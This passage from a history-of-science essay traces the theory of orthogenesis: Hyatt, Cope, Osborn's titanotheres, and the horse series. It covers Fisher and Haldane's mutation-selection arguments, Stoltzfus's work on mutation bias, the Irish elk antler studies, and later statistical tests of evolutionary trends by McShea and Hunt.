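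Hyatt had good evidence about the growth of individual shells but weaker evidence about groups, because he used growth stages to help decide which species had descended from which. If he placed a species late in its line because its young resembled the adults of another, he could not use that line to prove that growth repeats ancestry.

Edward Drinker Cope, another American, reached a similar law at about the same time. He thought that evolution added new stages to the end of an animal's growth and sped up the earlier ones to make room. On this view, the next step in evolution continues the animal's growth, so it is natural to expect evolution to follow a regular path. Cope later gave more weight to habit. He believed, for example, that the strains of running had reshaped the feet of hoofed mammals and that their young inherited the changes.

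The best-known series was that of the horse. In the 1870s Othniel Charles Marsh of Yale arranged American fossils in a sequence that began with a small animal with four toes on each front foot. Later animals were larger and had taller teeth and fewer toes, first three and then one. The sequence looked like a straight line to the modern horse, although later finds showed many branches. Even a straight line would not have favoured orthogenesis over selection, because speed and hard-wearing teeth are an advantage on open, grassy plains.

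Henry Fairfield Osborn, a younger colleague of Cope's who became president of the American Museum of Natural History, thought that selection could not explain the horns of the titanotheres, hoofed mammals distantly related to horses and rhinoceroses. The earliest titanotheres were hornless and no bigger than a sheep, while the last were larger than a rhinoceros and had a pair of large bony horns above the nose. In a 1929 monograph, Osborn divided them into several lines of descent that he believed had separated before any had horns. Yet horns had appeared in one line after another, always in the same part of the skull, and had begun as swellings that he considered too small to be useful.

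Osborn's argument is better than Eimer's because it combines dated fossils with repetition. If separate lines evolve the same feature without gaining any advantage from it, a shared internal tendency is a reasonable guess. But the argument depends on whether the lines were separate, which Osborn had to judge from incomplete skulls, and on whether the first swellings were useless. If titanotheres fought by pushing with their heads, a slightly thicker patch of bone would have protected its owner long before it could hurt a rival. Related animals with similar skulls and habits would have needed the thickening in the same place.

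### Trends that ended badly

Hyatt compared the last ammonites to old people. He believed that a group of species had a youth, a maturity and an old age, and that its decline was as natural as an individual's. Other palaeontologists extended this idea of racial old age to spiny trilobites and armoured reptiles, taking heavy ornament as a sign that a group was near its end.

Some thought the overgrown part itself had killed the species. They said the Irish elk had died out because of its antlers and that sabre-toothed cats had teeth too long to bite with. In the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Trueman described *Gryphaea*, a Jurassic oyster, as coiling more and more tightly until one half of its shell pressed against the other and the animal could not open it. The American palaeontologist Frederic Loomis had already suggested in 1905 that variation could acquire momentum, so that a trend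 that was useful at first would continue after it stopped being useful.

Orthogenesis was often a pessimistic theory. Hyatt expected even vigorous groups that had done well to decline, whereas Spencer had expected evolution to remove imperfection. Under orthogenesis, a group could keep evolving in a harmful direction, because the direction was fixed from within and did not respond to its consequences. Nägeli and Haacke were more hopeful, and Osborn thought most new characters led towards something useful from the start.

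Darwinians had possible explanations for the elk. Darwin himself had argued that males with large antlers win more mates, and that one part of the body may grow because another does. Perhaps selection had favoured larger deer and the antlers had grown with them. *Orthogenesis and “Runaway Evolution”* describes how Eimer replied by asking why selection had not broken the link if the antlers did so much harm. In the 1890s nobody knew how such links worked, and nobody published a proper set of antler measurements until the 1970s.

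But the story of death by antlers conflicts with Eimer's own theory. He wrote that "no absolutely injurious character" could continue to exist, since selection would remove it. If so, selection should have removed the deer with the most dangerous antlers and left the others to breed. A trend could exterminate the species only if almost no deer had smaller antlers. The palaeontologists who blamed the antlers therefore had to assume that variation was much more limited than anyone had demonstrated.

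Supporters of orthogenesis were also explaining extinctions after the event. Any extinct species had some conspicuous feature, and it is easy to blame that feature. Elephants have enormous tusks, and a peacock's tail looks like a handicap. If both animals had died out ten thousand years ago, supporters of orthogenesis would probably have blamed the tusks and the tail.

### The search for a mechanism

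Racial old age was the least promising of the several causes that supporters of orthogenesis proposed for it. An individual ages because its body accumulates damage, but a species starts again with young bodies in every generation, and nobody could say what part of the species grew old.

Loomis's idea of momentum had a similar weakness, as did the biological law of inertia that the Austrian palaeontologist Othenio Abel proposed in 1928 by analogy with physics. A rolling ball keeps moving unless something stops it, but each deer has to grow its own antlers. An evolutionary trend therefore continues only if something makes each new generation differ from the last in the same direction as before.

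Hormones looked more promising, because one small internal change could alter many parts of the body at once, whether or not the animal benefited. Doctors knew that an overactive pituitary gland could make people grow into giants or enlarge their jaws and hands. Franz Nopcsa, a Hungarian palaeontologist, suggested that the same gland accounted for the size of the giant dinosaurs.

William Dickson Lang of the British Museum had a different explanation for fossil bryozoans, tiny colonial animals that build walls of calcium carbonate around themselves. He thought their tissues produced more and more calcium carbonate, and that the animals had to deposit the surplus as thicker walls and elaborate ornament until they had almost sealed themselves in. Lang believed this had happened repeatedly in separate lines, each of which then died out.

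Hormones and surplus shell material can both explain how a part becomes too large in one animal, but not why it keeps getting larger over generations. For that, each generation of dinosaurs would need a more active gland than the last, and each generation of bryozoans would have to secrete more calcium carbonate. Nopcsa and Lang still had to explain why the gland or the tissue would keep changing in that direction.

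Others looked for the cause in the chemistry of heredity. A complicated molecule can change only in certain ways, because its structure permits some reactions and excludes others. If related species had inherited similar hereditary material, it might tend to change in similar ways, which would explain why horns appeared in several lines of titanotheres. This was the most plausible proposal in principle, but biologists could not work out which changes the hereditary material allowed until they knew what it was.

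The zoologist Charles Otis Whitman of the University of Chicago claimed much less, so he needed none of these speculations. He argued that an organism's development rules out some variations and makes others more likely. This requires no goal or drive towards perfection, and Whitman saw no conflict between it and natural selection. Selection would still determine which variants survived, but from a limited range.

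Whitman also had a better method than most, since he bred pigeons for many years and could watch variation as it occurred. Some rock pigeons have dark chequers over most of the wing, while others have only two dark bars. Darwin had thought the barred pattern was the original. Whitman concluded that the chequers came first, and that evolution was reducing them to bars and finally to a plain wing. He reported that he could breed barred birds from chequered ones, but not chequered birds from barred ones. His results appeared in 1919, nine years after his death, as *Orthogenetic Evolution in Pigeons*.

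Both a built-in direction and ordinary inheritance would produce a one-way result like this. Breeders later established that the chequered pattern is dominant over the barred one, so a bird with one hereditary factor of each kind looks chequered. When two such birds mate, on average one in four of their chicks inherits the barred factor from both parents and has bars. Two barred birds have no chequered factor to pass on, so they never have chequered chicks. Whitman would therefore have seen a one-way result even if new variation arose equally often in both directions. His general point about development does not depend on the pigeons.

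Osborn claimed more than Whitman, though he admitted that he could explain less. Like Cope, he first believed that animals inherit the effects of their parents' habits. When that belief became hard to defend, he gave a lecture in the 1890s on the search for the "unknown factors" of evolution, which he never found. He called the first traces of new characters "rectigradations", and in the 1930s he renamed the process "aristogenesis", from the Greek for "best". He conceded that he was describing how new characters appeared and did not know what caused them.

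Osborn's terms gave nobody a way to calculate when a horn would appear, how large it would grow or when it would stop. He could reasonably say that a pattern may be real before anyone can explain it, since Kepler described the orbits of the planets correctly decades before Newton explained them. But astronomers could test Kepler's laws by calculating where Mars would be the next year and then checking the sky.

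## Why biologists abandoned orthogenesis

In 1920 Francis Bather, a palaeontologist at the British Museum, gave an address on fossils to the British Association. He discussed a principle that many of his colleagues seemed to have accepted, that a race, once started on a course, keeps to it no matter how conditions change or how much its members suffer. The wording in a report of the address, printed on the same journal page as Carus-Wilson's *Flint problems*, is "Straight as a Roman road, it will go on to that appointed end".

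Thirty years later few English-speaking biologists would have defended that principle. Over the same few decades, geneticists had worked out how heredity operates and argued that mutation was too weak to steer evolution. Palaeontologists had collected more fossils and found that the lineages famous for evolving in a straight line had branched and changed direction. The word "orthogenesis" had also become an embarrassment, though that was not evidence against the theory. The genetic argument did the most to discredit orthogenesis, although it proved less than the geneticists thought.

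### Mutation against selection

Eimer and Osborn could only guess at what happened in the hereditary material. From about 1910, the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students bred enormous numbers of fruit flies and watched mutations appear. Some flies had white eyes instead of red, and others had short, curled or missing wings. Most of the mutations were harmful, and they showed no common direction. In 1928 the geneticist Edgar Altenburg wrote that orthogenesis "contradicts all that we know about mutations" (quoted in Griggs, *The course of evolution*).

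Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two of the British founders of the mathematical theory of evolution, argued that even if mutation leaned one way, selection would overpower it. This answered a possible defense of orthogenesis, that a leaning too slight to detect in a laboratory could still matter over a million years.

Fisher began with Darwin's mistaken belief that the characters of two parents blend in their offspring. Blending would destroy half the variation in a population every generation or two, so a species would need a constant, large supply of new variation, and whatever directed that supply could direct evolution. But Mendel had shown that parents pass on hereditary factors intact, so a population can keep its variation for a very long time with few new mutations.

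Suppose a gene has two equally useful versions, or alleles, A and B. In each generation, mutation turns one in every 100,000 copies of A into B, and B never changes back. After *t* generations, the remaining fraction of A is (1 − 0.00001)ᵗ. This falls to a half when *t* is about 0.693 ÷ 0.00001, or roughly 69,000 generations.

Fisher thought this showed how feeble mutation was, but 69,000 generations might not seem long to a palaeontologist. At five years per generation, that is about 345,000 years, and the fossil record of horses covers more than 50 million. Even a feeble pressure would have had plenty of time if nothing had opposed it.

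The argument therefore depends on what happens when selection opposes the mutation. Suppose that carriers of B leave 1 per cent fewer offspring, a difference that no naturalist would notice in the field. In each generation mutation adds about 0.00001 to the frequency of B, while selection removes about 0.01 times whatever frequency B has reached. The gain and the loss are equal when

frequency of B = mutation rate ÷ disadvantage = 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001

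The frequency of B therefore stays near 0.1 per cent. If chance raised it to 1 per cent, selection would remove about ten times as many copies as mutation supplied, and the frequency would fall again. (The exact figure depends on whether one copy of B is enough to cause the disadvantage.) Because the balance is stable, B would not become more common with more time.

In *The Causes of Evolution*, Haldane (1932) considered X-ray experiments that had made mutations about 150 times as frequent as normal. He calculated that even at that rate, a new type that appeared only in animals inheriting the mutation from both parents would stay quite rare if it had a disadvantage of one in two thousand. Mutation could overcome selection only if the disadvantage were about as small as the mutation rate itself.

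Fisher concluded that all the theories in which something inside the organism directs evolution by controlling its mutations "must be set aside" (quoted in Stoltzfus 2018, *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*). If Fisher was right, the ratio of two numbers had settled the question, and biologists didn't need more fossil evidence, such as titanothere skulls. The historian William Provine considered this argument one of the vital contributions of mathematical genetics to the success of the modern theory. Julian Huxley, Simpson and the ornithologist Ernst Mayr all relied on it.

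Haldane asked his readers not to reject the argument unless they found a fallacy in the mathematics. The mathematics was sound, but he had calculated how common an allele would become when it was already present or mutation kept supplying it. The calculation did not cover a population that has to wait for a new allele to arise.

### When evolution has to wait

Haldane himself came close to seeing that if evolution must wait for a mutation, it may matter a great deal which one arises first. He imagined a breeder of humans with unlimited knowledge and power. From the genes people already carry, the breeder might produce a race with the intellect of Shakespeare and the stature of Primo Carnera, a giant boxer of the time. But the breeder could not produce angels, because "for the moral character or for the wings" he would have to await suitable mutations.

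Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, worked out the consequences of some mutations occurring more often than others. Suppose either of two mutations would help a bacterium survive an antibiotic, and the population has neither. The common mutation occurs ten times as often as the rare one, but gives an advantage of 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

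Most new mutations disappear even when they are useful, because the few individuals that carry them may die by accident. Haldane had shown in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. That makes 2 per cent for the common mutation and 4 per cent for the rare one. But the common mutation gets ten chances for every one that the rare mutation gets. If *u* is the mutation rate, with 1 for the common mutation and 2 for the rare one, the ratio of the two outcomes is

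(u₁ × s₁) ÷ (u₂ × s₂) = (10 × 1) ÷ (1 × 2) = 5

The population therefore ends up with the less useful mutation about five times out of six. A tenfold difference in mutation rate has the same effect as a tenfold difference in usefulness.

Stronger selection doesn't change this. If both mutations become five times as useful, the ratio is still 5, and Stoltzfus found no change in simulations that varied the strength of selection 200-fold. The rarity of mutations doesn't matter either. The formula is most accurate when they are very rare, because then one mutation has usually spread or vanished before the next arrives. It closely matched the results in simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 individuals. It was less accurate in larger populations, of up to a million, but the more common mutation still had an advantage.

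When both variants were present from the start of the same simulations, each at a frequency of only 0.5 per cent, mutation bias had practically no effect and the more useful variant nearly always won. Stoltzfus compares the two situations to a buffet and a sushi conveyor. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry. At a conveyor that carries five pieces of salmon for every piece of tuna, a hungry customer who slightly prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon, because the dishes come past one at a time.

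The biologists who built on Fisher and Haldane thought populations stored so much variation that selection could always act without new mutations. This describes a farmer selecting for heavier cattle reasonably well, since a herd already varies in many genes that affect weight, but it describes a virus adapting to a new host much less well.

Experiments have confirmed that biased mutation can influence adaptation. DNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A change between A and G, or between C and T, is a transition, and any other change of letter is a transversion. Each letter has one possible transition and two possible transversions, so if all changes were equally likely, transitions would be half as common as transversions. In many organisms, transitions are more common than that.

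Stoltzfus describes a 2012 experiment in which Justin Meyer and colleagues let a virus evolve in 48 separate cultures of *E. coli*. In about half, the virus evolved a new way to enter the bacterial cell. Among the mutations that appeared more than once, transitions occurred 181 times and transversions 42 times, a ratio of 4.3, where unbiased mutation would give 0.5. Stoltzfus and David McCandlish then collected similar cases in which separate populations had adapted by the same change. The ratio of transitions to transversions was four to seven times what unbiased mutation would give in 389 such events from laboratories, and two to three times in 231 events from nature.

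Biologists long believed that transitions alter proteins more gently than transversions do, but measurements of the effects of many mutations showed no important difference. This is evidence against the idea that transitions were simply more useful. A 2015 experiment by Alejandro Couce and colleagues is more persuasive because they changed the mutation bias itself. They used strains of *E. coli* with different faults in DNA repair, each of which makes different mutations common. As the dose of an antibiotic rose, each strain tended to become resistant through the kinds of mutation that its fault favoured.

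So Fisher was wrong to set aside every theory in which variation influences the direction of evolution. But orthogenesis required variation to drive a trait against selection, as if antlers could keep growing until they killed the deer, and mutation bias can't do that. In the antibiotic example, both mutations are useful, and the bias affects only which improvement the population gets. A harmful allele still stalls near 0.1 per cent, as Fisher and Haldane said, although slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance in small populations if selection against them is weak enough.

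The known biases in mutation also concern small chemical changes, and nobody has shown that mutations favour longer horns or plainer wings. An animal's development could in principle create such a bias. If a change in any one of four genes would produce spots, and a change in only one gene would produce stripes, spots will arise four times as often, other things being equal. This is close to what Whitman, the pigeon breeder, meant when he said that development makes some variations more likely than others.

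A steady bias in mutation might even produce a trend. Stoltzfus simulated a protein that evolved only by useful steps while mutation favoured the letters G and C, and its composition gradually shifted in the direction of the bias. The shift lasted only when the protein had several good designs available. When there was a single best design, the protein still reached it, by a slightly different route. Unlike the trends Bather described, such a trend has no predetermined end, and selection can still stop it.

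### The horse series becomes a tree

As fossil collections grew, paleontology gave less and less support to the idea that evolution follows straight lines. The best-known example of such a line was Marsh's short sequence of fossil horses from the 1870s. By 1932 Haldane could report more than 260 fossil species on or near the line of descent of the horse and its living relatives. This was mainly due to the work of Osborn and his colleagues, which did a good deal to undermine Osborn's own theory.

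Simpson used this material in *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944) to argue that the processes geneticists studied in living populations could account for the fossil record. If an internal drive had directed the evolution of horses, one might expect their features to advance together, but he found that tooth height and body size had changed at different rates. Some lines had branched repeatedly, and some changes had reversed.

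For over 30 million years most horses were small or medium-sized animals that ate leaves. Around 20 million years ago the horse family split into many branches. Some horses kept their low teeth and went on eating leaves, and a few of these grew large. Others developed tall teeth and ate grass. Most of the grass-eaters kept three toes on each foot, and for millions of years they lived alongside their one-toed relatives. Horses in several branches became smaller. *Nannippus*, a three-toed grass-eater about the size of a gazelle, survived in North America until a few million years ago.

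Marsh's sequence looked straight partly because only one genus of the horse family is still alive, the one that includes horses, donkeys and zebras. Tracing the ancestors of a single living genus always produces one unbranched line, however many branches the family had. If *Nannippus* had survived instead, museums would probably show a series in which horses grew larger, then shrank, and never lost their side toes.

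The horse family counts against orthogenesis because its branches evolved in different directions. If a direction were built into the group, most of its members should have followed it. Branching alone does not refute orthogenesis, since Osborn believed that several separate lines of titanotheres had all evolved horns.

Simpson attributed the real trends to selection that favoured the same traits for a long time. Grass and the grit on it wear teeth down, so a grazing horse with taller teeth could feed itself for more years. Selection, unlike an internal drive, explains why teeth became taller in the horses that ate grass and stayed low in those that ate leaves.

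Why horses' side toes shrank is less clear. The botanist Robert Griggs complained in 1938 that anyone who credits natural selection with the change must prove that every slight reduction was an advantage. His standard is too strict, because a part can also shrink as a side effect of some other useful change. But he was right that nobody had measured the advantage, and nobody can directly measure how fast an extinct horse ran.

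At such points Simpson relied on Fisher and Haldane. Stoltzfus (2017), in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*, says that Simpson would argue that an apparent trend probably wasn't one, then conclude that selection must have caused it anyway because there was no alternative. This criticism is unfair to Simpson's work on teeth, where he had positive evidence, but it is reasonable for explanations that rested mainly on the supposed weakness of mutation.

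Other favourite examples also failed. Simpson argued that the long teeth of sabre-toothed cats had been useful until conditions changed. In 1959 the British palaeontologist Anthony Hallam measured samples of *Gryphaea*, the oyster whose shell had supposedly coiled until it could no longer open, and did not find the steady tightening that Trueman had described. Later statistical surveys of fossil lineages found that few changed steadily in one direction.

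### The antlers of the Irish elk

The Irish elk was harder to explain away, because it did have enormous antlers and did go extinct. Naturalists had argued about it since before Darwin, when it featured in debates over whether species could die out. Supporters of orthogenesis blamed the antlers for the extinction, and in popular versions the animals caught them in trees or sank into Irish bogs under the weight.

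Haldane pointed out that selection could also ruin a species. A stag with larger antlers than his rivals may win more mates, even if all the stags would be better off with smaller ones. Haldane suspected that in some cases "the species literally sank under the weight of its own armaments", though he admitted that his examples were uncertain. On this view, a harmful trend is no evidence for orthogenesis, because competition within a species can also produce such a trend.

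In the same year Julian Huxley, a grandson of T. H. Huxley, explained the antlers by the way animals grow. He had found that the size of a part often follows the formula

y = b × xᵏ

where *x* is the size of the body, *y* is the size of the part, and *b* and *k* are constants. If *k* is 1, the part keeps the same proportion to the body. If *k* is 2, an animal twice as large has a part four times as large. Biologists call this kind of relationship allometry. If it held among deer, selection for larger bodies would have produced disproportionately large antlers as a by-product, even if the antlers were a nuisance. Simpson accepted this explanation, and it became the standard reply to the orthogenetic story.

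It remained a conjecture until the early 1970s, when Stephen Jay Gould tested it. He collected measurements from 79 animals and plotted antler length against shoulder height for 18 kinds of true deer, the group that includes red deer and fallow deer. In his 1974 paper, the Irish elk lay exactly on one line fitted to these points and about 13 per cent above another, fitted by a different method. Gould concluded that the elk's antlers were roughly as large as one would expect for a deer of its size. The moose needed explaining instead, because its antlers are small for its size.

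Unlike Huxley, Gould thought selection had probably favoured the antlers themselves, as a display to rivals and females, and that body size might have increased as a result. But he agreed that growth linked antler size to body size, and his graph became a textbook example of how the development of the whole animal limits the evolution of its parts.

Gould's graph was less reliable than it looked. Tsuboi, Kopperud and colleagues (2024), in *Antler Allometry, the Irish Elk and Gould Revisited*, traced his figures for other deer to a hunter's handbook of 1903. The fallow deer's shoulder height of 91.0 centimetres apparently came from the remark "about 3 feet". Gould had also used the largest recorded antlers of each species instead of the average. The method that put the elk exactly on the line calculates the slope from how widely each measurement varies, so it can give a steep slope even when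 the two measurements are unrelated.

Tsuboi and colleagues started again with 568 museum specimens from 57 species and subspecies of deer. They photographed each skull from 40 to 50 angles, built a three-dimensional computer model and calculated antler volume. The average Irish elk in their sample carried 25.5 litres of antler, more than twice the average of any other deer.

Whether that is too much for the elk's size depends on which deer it is compared with. Across the whole deer family, the regression predicts 25.3 litres for an animal as large as the elk, which is almost exactly what the elk had. Among the true deer alone, the group Gould used, it predicts 17.5 litres, so the elk's antlers were nearly 50 per cent larger than expected. If the line is fitted without the elk, they were more than twice the expected size. The researchers see no clear biological reason to prefer one group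 to the other.

The researchers reject Gould's explanation for other reasons, even though this might seem to leave part of it intact. If growth ties antlers to bodies, larger adults within a species should have disproportionately large antlers. Gould reported this pattern in the Irish elk, but the new study found no sign of it in 24 elk, a sample too small for a precise answer. The evidence from other deer is better. In the 21 species with enough specimens, antler volume on average increased only in proportion to body size, and in most species body size explained well under half of the variation in antlers.

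Deer species also fall far from the regression line. Fallow deer, the elk's closest living relatives, have antlers 35 per cent larger than the true-deer regression predicts, while the European moose has half the predicted volume or less. Since antler size has evolved so freely in other deer, the elk could probably have evolved smaller antlers if its own had been doing serious harm.

One version of the growth explanation has not been ruled out. In young red deer, antlers grow much faster than the body until the age of about six. If this phase became longer in the elk's ancestors during a rapid increase in size, the antlers could have grown with the body for a time. This remains a guess because nobody knows how quickly Irish elk matured.

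Tsuboi and colleagues also report no evidence that the antlers contributed to the extinction. The orthogenetic explanation therefore fails whatever the mechanism, because the harm it was meant to explain may never have happened. The antlers most likely evolved because they helped males win mates, as Darwin suggested. Huxley and Gould had good reasons to reject orthogenesis, but their alternatives rested on little measurement or on poor data, and their readers still accepted them for decades.

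### A word to avoid

Orthogenesis had become disreputable before most of this evidence existed. In November 1938, six years before Simpson's book, Griggs began a talk to palaeontologists in Washington by saying that showing any interest in the subject was perhaps "a somewhat dangerous admission". He said many biologists thought it was a relic of "the mystical childhood" of evolutionary theory.

Griggs described hostility between palaeontologists, who saw trends in their fossils, and geneticists, who, he complained, withdrew "to their milk bottles to nurse their Drosophila" (fruit flies). But he accepted the geneticists' main objection, that "orthogenesis" had often been a name rather than an explanation. He therefore defended a much weaker view than Eimer's. He said that evolution follows definite trends, that nobody knew why, and that mapping these trends would help to classify plants and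 animals.

His examples show how limited this claim was. A lamprey may have 400 vertebrae, a cod has 52 and a human has 33. A cat has 30 teeth and a lynx 28. Griggs warned that these were not actual lines of descent. Like Eimer's row of butterflies, they also can't show what caused the differences. A geneticist could accept all his numbers without believing in an internal drive, and some did accept the trends. Griggs quotes a textbook by the zoologist H. H. Newman, who called directed evolution a law but denied that orthogenesis explained it.

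Mayr reportedly helped make the word "orthogenesis" taboo. He was the first editor of the journal *Evolution*, and by one account he advised a palaeontologist in 1948 to leave the word out of a paper because so many geneticists thought it implied a supernatural force. That suspicion was fair to some later writers who used the word, but not to Eimer, who had looked for physical causes. A single letter can't have done much by itself, and Griggs's nervousness ten years earlier shows that Mayr was repeating a common opinion.

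The Princeton palaeontologist Glenn Jepsen reviewed the subject in 1949 and favoured selection. The title of his article, *Selection, "Orthogenesis," and the Fossil Record*, put the suspect word in quotation marks. That year Jepsen, Mayr and Simpson (1949) also edited *Genetics, Paleontology, and Evolution* for a committee of the US National Research Council. Griggs's two camps were now producing books together, and a young palaeontologist who wanted to join them had good reason to avoid the word "orthogenesis".

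Stoltzfus warns that the winners wrote much of the history of this dispute and made their opponents look more foolish than they were. He has his own theory to promote, but the warning is sensible. Biologists had good evidence that no drive carries species to extinction, but much weaker grounds for believing that variation never influences the direction of evolution. The bad reputation of orthogenesis made the two claims easy to confuse.

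The mathematics of the time also made the difference hard to see. Until 1969 theorists had no standard way to calculate how fast evolution goes when it depends on new mutations, because their models began with all the relevant alleles present. Stoltzfus found no term for mutation in any of the hundreds of equations in a 1977 textbook on the mathematical foundations of the subject. In 1985 John Maynard Smith and colleagues wrote that the old view of biased variation "deserves reexamination", but by Stoltzfus's account nobody took up the suggestion for sixteen years.

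## How trends arise without a drive, and what direction remains

Life consisted entirely of single cells for more than a billion years, and it now includes redwoods and blue whales. In many groups, the average organism has also become larger. Once orthogenesis was rejected, these increases needed another explanation. Since the 1970s, palaeontologists have understood that both average and maximum size can rise even if every lineage is as likely to shrink as to grow.

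### A random walk with a floor

Suppose eight lineages start at size 0, representing the smallest size at which an organism can live. At each step, a lineage grows or shrinks by one, with equal chance. If it would shrink below 0, it stays at 0. (Students play the same game with coins in UC Santa Cruz's *Evolutionary trends exercise*.) Three steps can turn out in eight equally likely ways, so suppose each lineage follows a different one.

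| Steps | Size after each step | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| up, up, up | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| up, up, down | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| up, down, up | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| up, down, down | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| down, up, up | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| down, up, down | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| down, down, up | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| down, down, down | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The final sizes add up to 8, so the average has risen from 0 to 1.0, and the largest is 3. The table has twelve upward steps and twelve downward ones, but the floor blocked eight of the downward steps, which accounts for the whole rise in the average. Without the floor, the average would have stayed at 0, though one lineage would still have reached 3.

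The average keeps rising after that, but more and more slowly. After 100 steps it is about 7.5, and the most common size is still 0.

This is a passive trend, which undirected change produces when it starts near a lower limit. In a driven trend, change is more likely in one direction than in the other. If each lineage had three chances in four of growing at each step, the average would be about 50 after 100 steps, and hardly any lineage would still be near 0. Anyone who believes that life climbs by its own nature is predicting a driven trend, so a rising average is not enough to support that belief.

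Gould made this the centre of his case against progress. In a 1994 article in Scientific American, he argued that chemistry and physics had forced life to begin beside a "left wall", the simplest form that could survive and leave fossils. Bacteria remain there and are still the most common and successful organisms. A few lineages have moved right, towards greater complexity, while many others have moved left, unnoticed because simple organisms already fill that space.

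According to an essay on the blog Extinct (2023), the young Gould had once believed that improvement gave large groups of organisms the main direction of their history. In 1972 he and Niles Eldredge proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for most of their existence and that most change comes in bursts when new species form. Even that theory did little to weaken his belief at first.

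Gould was not the first to think of the wall, since Steven Stanley had used it in 1973 to explain trends in body size. The online essay *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses him of misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in progress. But he had real opponents, as McShea (1996) shows in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* by listing more than a dozen evolutionists who thought complexity generally increases, several of them writing in the 1980s and 1990s.

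*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* objects that, in Gould's account, organisms became more complex without any help from natural selection. But every step in the random walk could be an adaptation, as when a tapeworm's ancestors lost their gut because they lived surrounded by digested food. The steps are random only in the sense that, over many lineages, selection favours increases in complexity about as often as decreases.

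However, Gould's argument shows only that a rise in complexity could have been passive, so researchers still have to find out whether it was.

### How to tell the difference

McShea described three tests in the 1990s for telling driven trends from passive ones. The easiest is to track the minimum, meaning the size or complexity of a group's smallest or simplest members. If the minimum rises while the group is gaining species, the trend is probably driven, because in a passive trend some lineages stay near the lower limit. If the minimum doesn't change, the trend could be either kind, since a weak drive can leave a few lineages behind. A rising minimum is also poor evidence of a drive in a group that is losing species, because its smallest or simplest members may have died out.

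Another test uses a branch of the group that is well above the floor. Eight lineages that start at 50 and take the same three random steps end at 47, 49, 49, 49, 51, 51, 51 and 53, spread evenly around an average that is still 50. If the trend is passive, such a branch should not have a long tail of large species, even if the whole group does. If the branch is lopsided in the same way as the whole group, something is probably pushing lineages upward far from the floor as well.

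The most direct test for a drive compares ancestors with their descendants and counts the increases and decreases in complexity. As a diagram in *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates, the ancestors must not be too close to the minimum complexity, because the descendants of a very simple organism will probably be more complex with or without a drive. It is also hard to be sure that one fossil species descends from another.

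McShea applied such tests to complexity, which he defined as the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in a system. This definition ignores function, so a wrecked car is as complex as a working one, and a biologist can measure complexity without first deciding what each part is for. In vertebrates, he found no bias towards descendants having more complex backbones than their ancestors, which suggests a passive trend. In arthropods, the minimum number of limb types rose for a time, which suggests a driven one. The wavy seams on ammonite shells became more intricate over roughly the first half of the group's history, after which the average fell slightly. McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism" about complexity in animals as a whole.

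A stronger case for a driven trend appeared in 2008, when Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues compared ancient crustaceans with living relatives. The living animals had more specialised limbs in ten or eleven of twelve comparisons, depending on the measure. But this trend may have arisen without a drive. Identical legs can't become more alike, so almost any change makes them more different.

"Driven" therefore doesn't mean that complexity is useful or that the organism has a goal. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, objects that McShea's terms lead too quickly from the pattern to its cause. Several processes can produce the same pattern, and the size of a trend doesn't measure the strength of selection.

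Whether a trend is driven or passive still affects what we should expect next. McShea's 1994 example was intelligence in primates. If a general push raised it, further increases would be likely in most species, including ours. If the trend was passive, a species far above the minimum would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

### What single lineages do

Palaeontologists can also follow one lineage through successive layers of rock and ask whether it kept changing in the same direction. For a long time they disagreed about the answer because they judged the graphs by eye. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, replaced these judgements with statistics. Gene Hunt, a palaeontologist at the Smithsonian Institution, collected 251 series from 53 lineages, including molluscs, mammals and microscopic plankton. Each series followed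 one trait through between 6 and 114 samples. He fitted three models to every series:

- In directional change, the steps between samples have an average different from zero.
- In a random walk, the steps average zero, although the trait may still end up far from where it began.
- In stasis, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value.

A directional model always fits at least as well as a random walk, because it has an extra number to adjust. Hunt allowed for this with a standard score,

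AIC = 2K − 2 log L

where K is the number of adjustable quantities and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better, so each extra quantity costs two points. (He used a version with a correction for small samples.)

His teaching slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, include a trilobite lineage whose tails gained rings over about two million years. The palaeontologists who described it saw a pulse of change, while a later author cited it as gradual change. A model with one sudden jump received about 50 per cent of the support (score 7.42), a random walk 38 per cent (8.01), directional change 12 per cent (10.31) and stasis 0 per cent (49.48). The data rule out stasis but don't clearly favour a jump over a random walk, which may be why careful readers disagreed.

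In the full survey, directional change was the best fit for about 5 per cent of the series, a random walk for 49 per cent and stasis for 46 per cent. If lineages commonly evolved in a set direction for millions of years, as supporters of orthogenesis believed, directional change should have been the best fit far more often.

The result does not mean that selection is rare, because strong selection can change a species substantially without producing a long trend. Hunt reanalysed a series of about 5,000 fossil sticklebacks from an ancient lake where the sediment formed a countable layer every year. The fish had lost much of their bony armour, but earlier tests had failed to show that selection was responsible. Hunt tried a model in which a population evolves quickly towards the best value for its surroundings and slows down as it gets there, and it fitted the data conclusively better than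 a random walk. The samples were 250 years apart, which is extremely close for fossils. In an ordinary series, the change would have looked like a sudden jump between two periods of stasis.

*Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (2015), by Hunt, Melanie Hopkins and Scott Lidgard, extended the work to 709 series and added models in which a lineage jumps or switches from one kind of change to another. Directional change best described 9 per cent of the series, or 13 per cent including lineages that changed directionally for only part of the time. Simple stasis fitted 38 per cent, and the remaining 53 per cent fitted random walks or more complicated models. In Kjetil Voje's 2016 survey of 450 series, partly based on the same data, the figures were 12 per cent for directional change and 34 per cent for stasis. The true share of trends may be lower still, because palaeontologists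 would rather publish a trend than a lack of change.

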